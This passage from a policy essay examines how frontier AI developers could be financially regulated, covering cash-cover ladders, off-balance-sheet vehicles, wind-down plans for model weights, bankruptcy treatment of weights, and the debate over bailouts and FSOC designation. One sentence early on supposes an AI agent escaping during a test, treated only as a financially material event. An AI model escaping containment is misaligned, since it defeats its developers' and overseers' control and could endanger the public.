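| Within 24 hours | A missed payment, a lender's notice of default, or the loss of an insurance policy or computing contract |
| In advance, for approval | A sale or pledge of model weights, a new controlling owner, a dividend or share buyback |

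An outside auditor would check the yearly accounts, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. According to press reports, its auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents from others instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. A licensing authority could confirm a developer's cash balances directly with its banks. It could also appoint an expert to investigate the developer at the developer's expense, as British financial regulators can do with the firms they supervise.

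December's changes to the American bank ratings would be a poor model for these reports. *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) describes the changes as the latest of several steps that give nonfinancial considerations less weight, but a developer's largest loss could easily begin with a failure of security or testing. If an agent escapes during a test, that should count as financially material even if nobody has yet filed a claim.

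### A sample ladder

The ladder below is based on how many months a developer could pay its bills from liquid assets and existing revenue, without new investment. The calculation reduces that revenue to allow for customers who leave, and excludes money held for victims.

| Cover falls below | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | Weekly reports on cash | No limit |
| 12 months | A written funding plan within 30 days; no dividends, buybacks or new non-cancellable computing contracts | 90 days to carry out the plan |
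| 9 months, or the plan fails | No training run larger than the developer's largest so far | Until cover is back above 12 months |
| 6 months | All training stops, and the stop reserve pays for the pause | 60 days to find money or a buyer |
| 3 months | The developer loses its training licence and starts its wind-down plan | None |

Other events could trigger the same responses. If an insurer cancelled the developer's policy covering harm to outsiders, the developer might have to submit a plan for replacing it. If an auditor refused to approve the accounts, the authority might bar larger training runs.

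Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples begins its 12-month project with $2.25 billion, the amount the pause test required. It spends $125 million a month, so it starts with 18 months of cover. Its cover falls to 15 months after three months, 12 after six and 9 after nine. When the run ends, it has $750 million left, which is its six-month stop reserve. If it raised $1.5 billion after eight months, its cover would rise from 10 months to 22 and the restrictions would end.

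A start-up that raises money once a year would therefore often have to write a funding plan in ordinary circumstances. Lower triggers would make this less common, but the authority would have less time to act if investors did not provide more money. Publicity adds to the difficulty. Bank ratings are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run, whereas a listed developer might have to tell its shareholders about an order restricting its training.

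Wells Fargo spent seven years under a limit similar to the bar on larger training runs. In 2018, after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank kept serving its customers, and the Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025. Such a limit would hurt a developer much sooner than a bank, because the developer's customers can move to a better model within months. The bar could not replace the safety conditions, because the developer could still train a smaller model that turned out to be more dangerous.

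The last two responses should be close to automatic, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many problems but did not force the bank to fix them. A short extension would be a reasonable exception for a developer whose new investors had signed a binding contract.

A mutual insurer could do some of the routine checking, but it would still need a public authority behind it. Trout describes how INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. INPO had little formal power over the executives, but the regulator could take away the owner's licence.

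### How firms get around financial rules

Banks have found many ways to satisfy a rule without becoming safer, and developers could use versions of most of them.

A licensed developer could avoid supervision by moving its risky business elsewhere. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had a parent company and one main bank in Luxembourg, had another main bank in the Cayman Islands, and did much of its business in London. For years a different audit firm examined each bank, and no supervisor saw the whole group until regulators closed it for fraud in 1991. A licensed American developer could similarly have a sister company train a model abroad and then import the finished weights. The licence should therefore cover the whole group and any model it sells in the country, wherever the training took place.

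A firm can also avoid capital requirements by keeping obligations off its balance sheet. Before 2008, banks set up separate funds that borrowed money to buy mortgage securities, and promised to support the funds if lenders withdrew. International rules required no capital against such a promise if it lasted less than a year, so banks made promises lasting 364 days and renewed them. In December 2007 Citigroup had to take $49 billion of these funds' assets onto its own balance sheet.

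The AI industry's equivalent is the special-purpose vehicle, a separate company like the one that borrowed to build Meta's Louisiana data centre. Ramzanali cites an estimate that such vehicles hold at least $120 billion of debt that does not appear in technology companies' accounts. He adds that Meta's auditor approved the accounting for the Louisiana arrangement but marked it as a critical audit matter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants the government to ban listed companies from hiding data-centre investments this way, or at least to investigate the terms. A licensing authority could use a simpler rule and count every payment the group has promised to make, whoever owns the building. It should also look at payments due after the period its tests cover, because a 12-month test would give developers a reason to sign contracts whose large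 payments start in month 13.

A firm can also count assets that would be of little use in a crisis. On 10 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported $41 billion of liquid assets. The examiner in its bankruptcy found that two days later it could readily turn less than $2 billion of them into cash, largely because it had pledged the rest to other banks. A developer might similarly report liquid assets of 10, made up of 3 in cash, 4 in an unused credit line, 2 in shares of other AI companies and 1 in credits for future computing. After a serious accident the lender could cancel the credit line, the shares would probably fall, and the developer could not use the credits to pay wages. The authority should therefore count only the 3 in cash.

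Borrowing can make a firm look stronger on the day of a test. At the end of its second quarter in 2008, Lehman removed about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet by treating short-term loans as sales, and took the assets back days later. Testing monthly averages instead would prevent the simplest version of this. Icelandic banks went further and lent money to people who used it to buy the banks' own shares. An official inquiry found that about a quarter of the three largest banks' capital in mid-2008 was of this weak kind.

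For AI developers, the danger is that the money comes from a supplier. Suppose a developer has capital of 1 and needs 5. A cloud company buys new shares worth 4, and the developer agrees to buy computing worth 4 from it over the next year. The developer passes the test today, but its capital falls back towards 1 as it uses the computing. Ramzanali would ban such circular investments if they proved to be a direct cause of a crash. He argues that the suppliers' profits would then go to ordinary investors, who could reinvest them in AI through more varied portfolios.

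A ban seems excessive for a licence, because the supplier's cash could pay for a safe stop. Basel III is a milder precedent, which deducts from banks' capital any shares they hold in each other to inflate it. The authority could deduct a supplier's investment up to the amount the developer has promised to spend with that supplier. For Anthropic, this would remove at most the $26 billion of shares that its industrial partners agreed to buy in November, leaving about $211 billion of liquid assets.

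### Living wills for banks

Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have had to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go bankrupt without public money or wider damage. A plan identifies the services that must continue, the businesses the bank could sell and the cash each part would need. In most of the largest banks' plans, only the parent company goes bankrupt, and its shareholders and bondholders take the losses while the subsidiaries keep operating.

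The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly reject a bank's resolution plan. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, including Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's second attempt also failed, and it could not set up new foreign banking units or buy non-bank companies until it submitted an acceptable plan in 2017.

Bank failures have not followed resolution plans closely. Silicon Valley Bank submitted its first plan in December 2022, about three months before it collapsed, and the FDIC still needed more than two weeks to find a buyer. Switzerland had prepared a resolution of Credit Suisse but chose to arrange its sale to UBS with state guarantees. Planning is still useful, because a buyer or an official can't do much over a weekend without a list of the firm's contracts, critical staff and subsidiaries.

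### A wind-down plan for a developer

A developer has fewer businesses to separate than a bank, but its plan would have to deal with the weights.

| Question | Possible answer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | A separate subsidiary with its own security staff, which an approved custodian takes over when the wind-down begins | A trust holding 12 months of costs |
| Who may buy them? | Licensed developers, or other buyers the authority has approved | The buyer |
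| How long do customers keep the service? | At least six months, on unchanged terms | The customers, through normal charges |
| Who monitors released models? | The buyer or, if there is none, an independent evaluator | The buyer, or the trust |
| Where do injured outsiders rank? | Ahead of suppliers and unsecured lenders | Those creditors, who recover less |

In a related arrangement, software customers already pay an escrow company to hold a copy of a supplier's code in case the supplier closes. But an extra copy of a frontier model's weights would give thieves another target, so it would be safer for the custodian to take over the existing servers and guards. The start-up budgeted $200 million a year for testing, security and guarding the weights, so its trust would need at most that much a year.

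Restricting who can buy the weights may reduce what creditors recover. If a licensed developer offered 300 for the weights and an unlicensed investment fund offered 500, the restriction would cost the creditors 200. The authority could reduce this loss by approving several buyers in advance, so that they would bid against each other. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports an FDIC proposal to approve certain small bank mergers automatically unless the agency asks for more information within 21 days. For model weights, the authority's silence should instead count as a refusal, because a sale cannot be reversed once the buyer has copied the file. If no acceptable buyer appeared, the custodian would have to store or delete the weights, and the creditors would get nothing for them.

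Keeping a closing developer's service running should be relatively cheap. Anthropic's revenue covers the cost of serving its customers several times over, so a developer with even half its margin could pay for computing and a small staff. Published weights are harder to deal with. The trust could pay an evaluator to collect reports of newly discovered dangers and warn the companies that run the model, but it couldn't make them stop running it.

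### What bankruptcy law would do with the weights

Failed banks and insurers have their own closure procedures, run by officials who can act quickly. A failed developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy, where a judge supervises and either a trustee or the existing managers run the company. No frontier developer is known to have gone through bankruptcy in the United States, so how the law would treat model weights is partly guesswork.

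Parts of bankruptcy law would help the authority. A bankruptcy filing freezes most attempts to collect debts, but not the enforcement of safety laws, so the authority could still order the developer to guard its weights. A trustee who ran out of money might not be allowed to abandon them either. In 1986 the Supreme Court considered a bankrupt waste-oil company whose trustee had abandoned a contaminated site in New York, withdrawn its guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. The court ruled that trustees may not abandon property in breach of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. So that the authority can rely on that ruling, a licensing law should state that unguarded frontier weights are such a hazard. Suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because the customer is bankrupt, so the developer's computing would continue as long as it paid.

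The rules on sales offer less protection. A court normally approves the best offer for a bankrupt company's assets. A lender with a claim on the weights can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash and become their owner, so the authority should have to approve any pledge of weights as collateral. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign buyer, but it has no authority over a careless American one.

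When the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held the genetic data of some 15 million people. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without the customers' consent. The court appointed an ombudsman to advise on privacy, and in June it approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's former chief executive, which promised to honour the existing privacy policy. Bankruptcy law provides for a privacy ombudsman, but nothing requires a court to hear from an expert on dangerous AI models.

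A cloud company that holds a copy of a model's weights could go on selling the model after its developer closed, but would have no right to safety updates. If a bankrupt company cancels a licence to use its intellectual property, the licensee can usually keep using it in return for the agreed payments, and weights probably qualify as a trade secret while they stay secret. An ordinary customer, who just sends requests to the model, would probably have only a claim for damages.

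Bankruptcy law could also undermine the ladder. An authority may not revoke a licence solely because its holder is bankrupt, was insolvent before filing or has failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. NextWave, a telephone company, bid about $4.7 billion for radio licences in 1996 and went bankrupt before paying for them. The government cancelled the licences, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it had no right to. A developer with four months of cash might file for bankruptcy partly to keep its training licence. A court might still accept the ladder as a general test of financial responsibility, but a federal licensing law could remove the doubt by making an explicit exception to the bankruptcy rule.

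Injured outsiders would recover little under the usual order of payment in bankruptcy. Suppose 60 remains after the secured lenders have taken their collateral. Legal costs and guarding the weights take 10, and unpaid wages take 5. Victims are owed 25 and suppliers are owed 200 for abandoned computing contracts. The remaining 45 is divided in proportion to these claims, so victims receive 5 and suppliers 40. If the law ranked victims ahead of suppliers, victims would receive the full 25 and suppliers 20. Congress already ranks claims for deaths and injuries caused by drunk drivers ahead of ordinary creditors' claims. Under a 1968 Supreme Court decision, people harmed by a company's negligence while it operates in bankruptcy can also be paid ahead of older creditors, so someone injured the day after the filing might recover everything.

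### The dispute over a public rescue

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, a guarantee that would make lenders more willing to finance it. She backed away from the idea after a public outcry, and Sam Altman said he did not want the government to save OpenAI if it failed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Weeks later Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession.

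*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a May 2026 report by the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, treats these statements as the beginning of a campaign. It uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. This definition makes it hard to distinguish support from rescue. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists help the industry already receives, including federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart a Three Mile Island reactor that will power Microsoft's data centres.

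The main argument for a rescue is that a collapse could harm others. Eight American technology companies made up 36 percent of the S&P 500 index in March 2026, by Open Markets' count, and about 60 percent of Americans own shares. The Revolving Door Project, which also opposes a bailout, reports that the rating agency Fitch named a correction in AI markets as one of the two main short-term risks to the financial system. Hospitals and public agencies may depend on a failed developer's models, and a government has security reasons to keep the weights away from criminals and foreign rivals. Rescues can also cost less than they first appear. The government put about $80 billion into the American car industry from 2008 and lost about $9 billion of it.

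Open Markets replies that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that technology companies would not spread losses as banks do, and that other policies could deal better with the consequences of a crash. Its description of AI companies as not having worked out how to make money looks outdated, given Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The claim that AI lacks strategic importance is also hard to reconcile with the government's export controls on Anthropic's models. Its other arguments don't depend on either point. Customers can usually move to another model, as Sacks's remark implied, and a government can protect the economy without protecting one company's owners.

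Ramzanali also opposes a bailout, and says any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares in the company. He would rather have the government turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud service, continue paying for AI research that companies had stopped funding, and expand unemployment insurance. He wants Congress to prepare these measures before a crash, because he thinks it rushed its reforms after 2008.

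Trout is more concerned with what developers do before an accident if they expect a rescue, an effect that economists call charity hazard. If the developer with $200 billion at stake in the earlier judgment-proof example thought there was an even chance that the government would cover its loss, it would behave as if only $100 billion were at stake. It would spend nothing on care, and the chance of an accident would double to 10 percent.

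He thinks this matters for AI only if two conditions hold. The accident must be bad enough to bring an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as too important to let fail. He considers the first met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they fear, and the second increasingly likely. The government could also help through emergency services, cheap loans or contracts. But an accident might instead turn the public against the industry and lead to a crackdown. The more likely a developer thinks that is, the less it will rely on a rescue.

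How much a government rescue encourages carelessness depends on who benefits from it. General Motors' old shareholders lost their investment even though the government kept the company's factories open. A government could similarly lend a failed developer enough to guard its weights and serve its customers for six months, and be repaid first when the assets were sold. The owners would still lose everything, so expecting such a loan should not make them much more careless. A funded wind-down plan would make the loan smaller or unnecessary.

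### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) the job of ending investors' expectation that the government will shield them from losses when a large financial company fails. FSOC can designate a non-bank financial company, which places it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council, must vote in favour. FSOC has designated four companies, including AIG, but none is still designated.

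Designation applies only to companies that do mainly financial business, so it could not reach Anthropic or OpenAI, but it could reach a large private credit firm that lent to data centres. FSOC's March proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would make that less likely. The council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market, and consider a single company only if that failed. It would then have to show that the benefits of designation justified the costs, taking into account how likely the company was to get into trouble, and give the company a chance to fix the problem. The threat would also have to be capable of inflicting "severe damage" on the wider economy, a higher standard than the current one.

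Suppose a lender's failure would cost the economy $200 billion, and supervision would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of failure. If that chance is 2 percent a year without supervision, supervision saves an expected $2 billion a year, which is more than it costs. If it is 0.5 percent, supervision saves only $0.5 billion, and the council would not impose it. Nobody has the data to choose between those two figures for a firm that lends against AI chips, so the council's decision could depend on whose estimate it accepted.

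The council argues that a market-wide rule treats competitors equally and leaves the work to regulators who know the companies. Its proposal would also add falling asset values to the list of weaknesses the council looks for, which fits the worry about AI shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to propose the changes. They largely restore guidance from 2019, and Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that they would make the path to designation longer and narrower.

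The council was still working on the final text of the new guidance in July, when it also heard from its AI working group, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The agenda in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026) shows no vote on the guidance on 29 September. Until the council replaces its 2023 guidance, it can consider a company for designation without first trying a market-wide approach, so a lender to the AI industry would be somewhat easier to designate.
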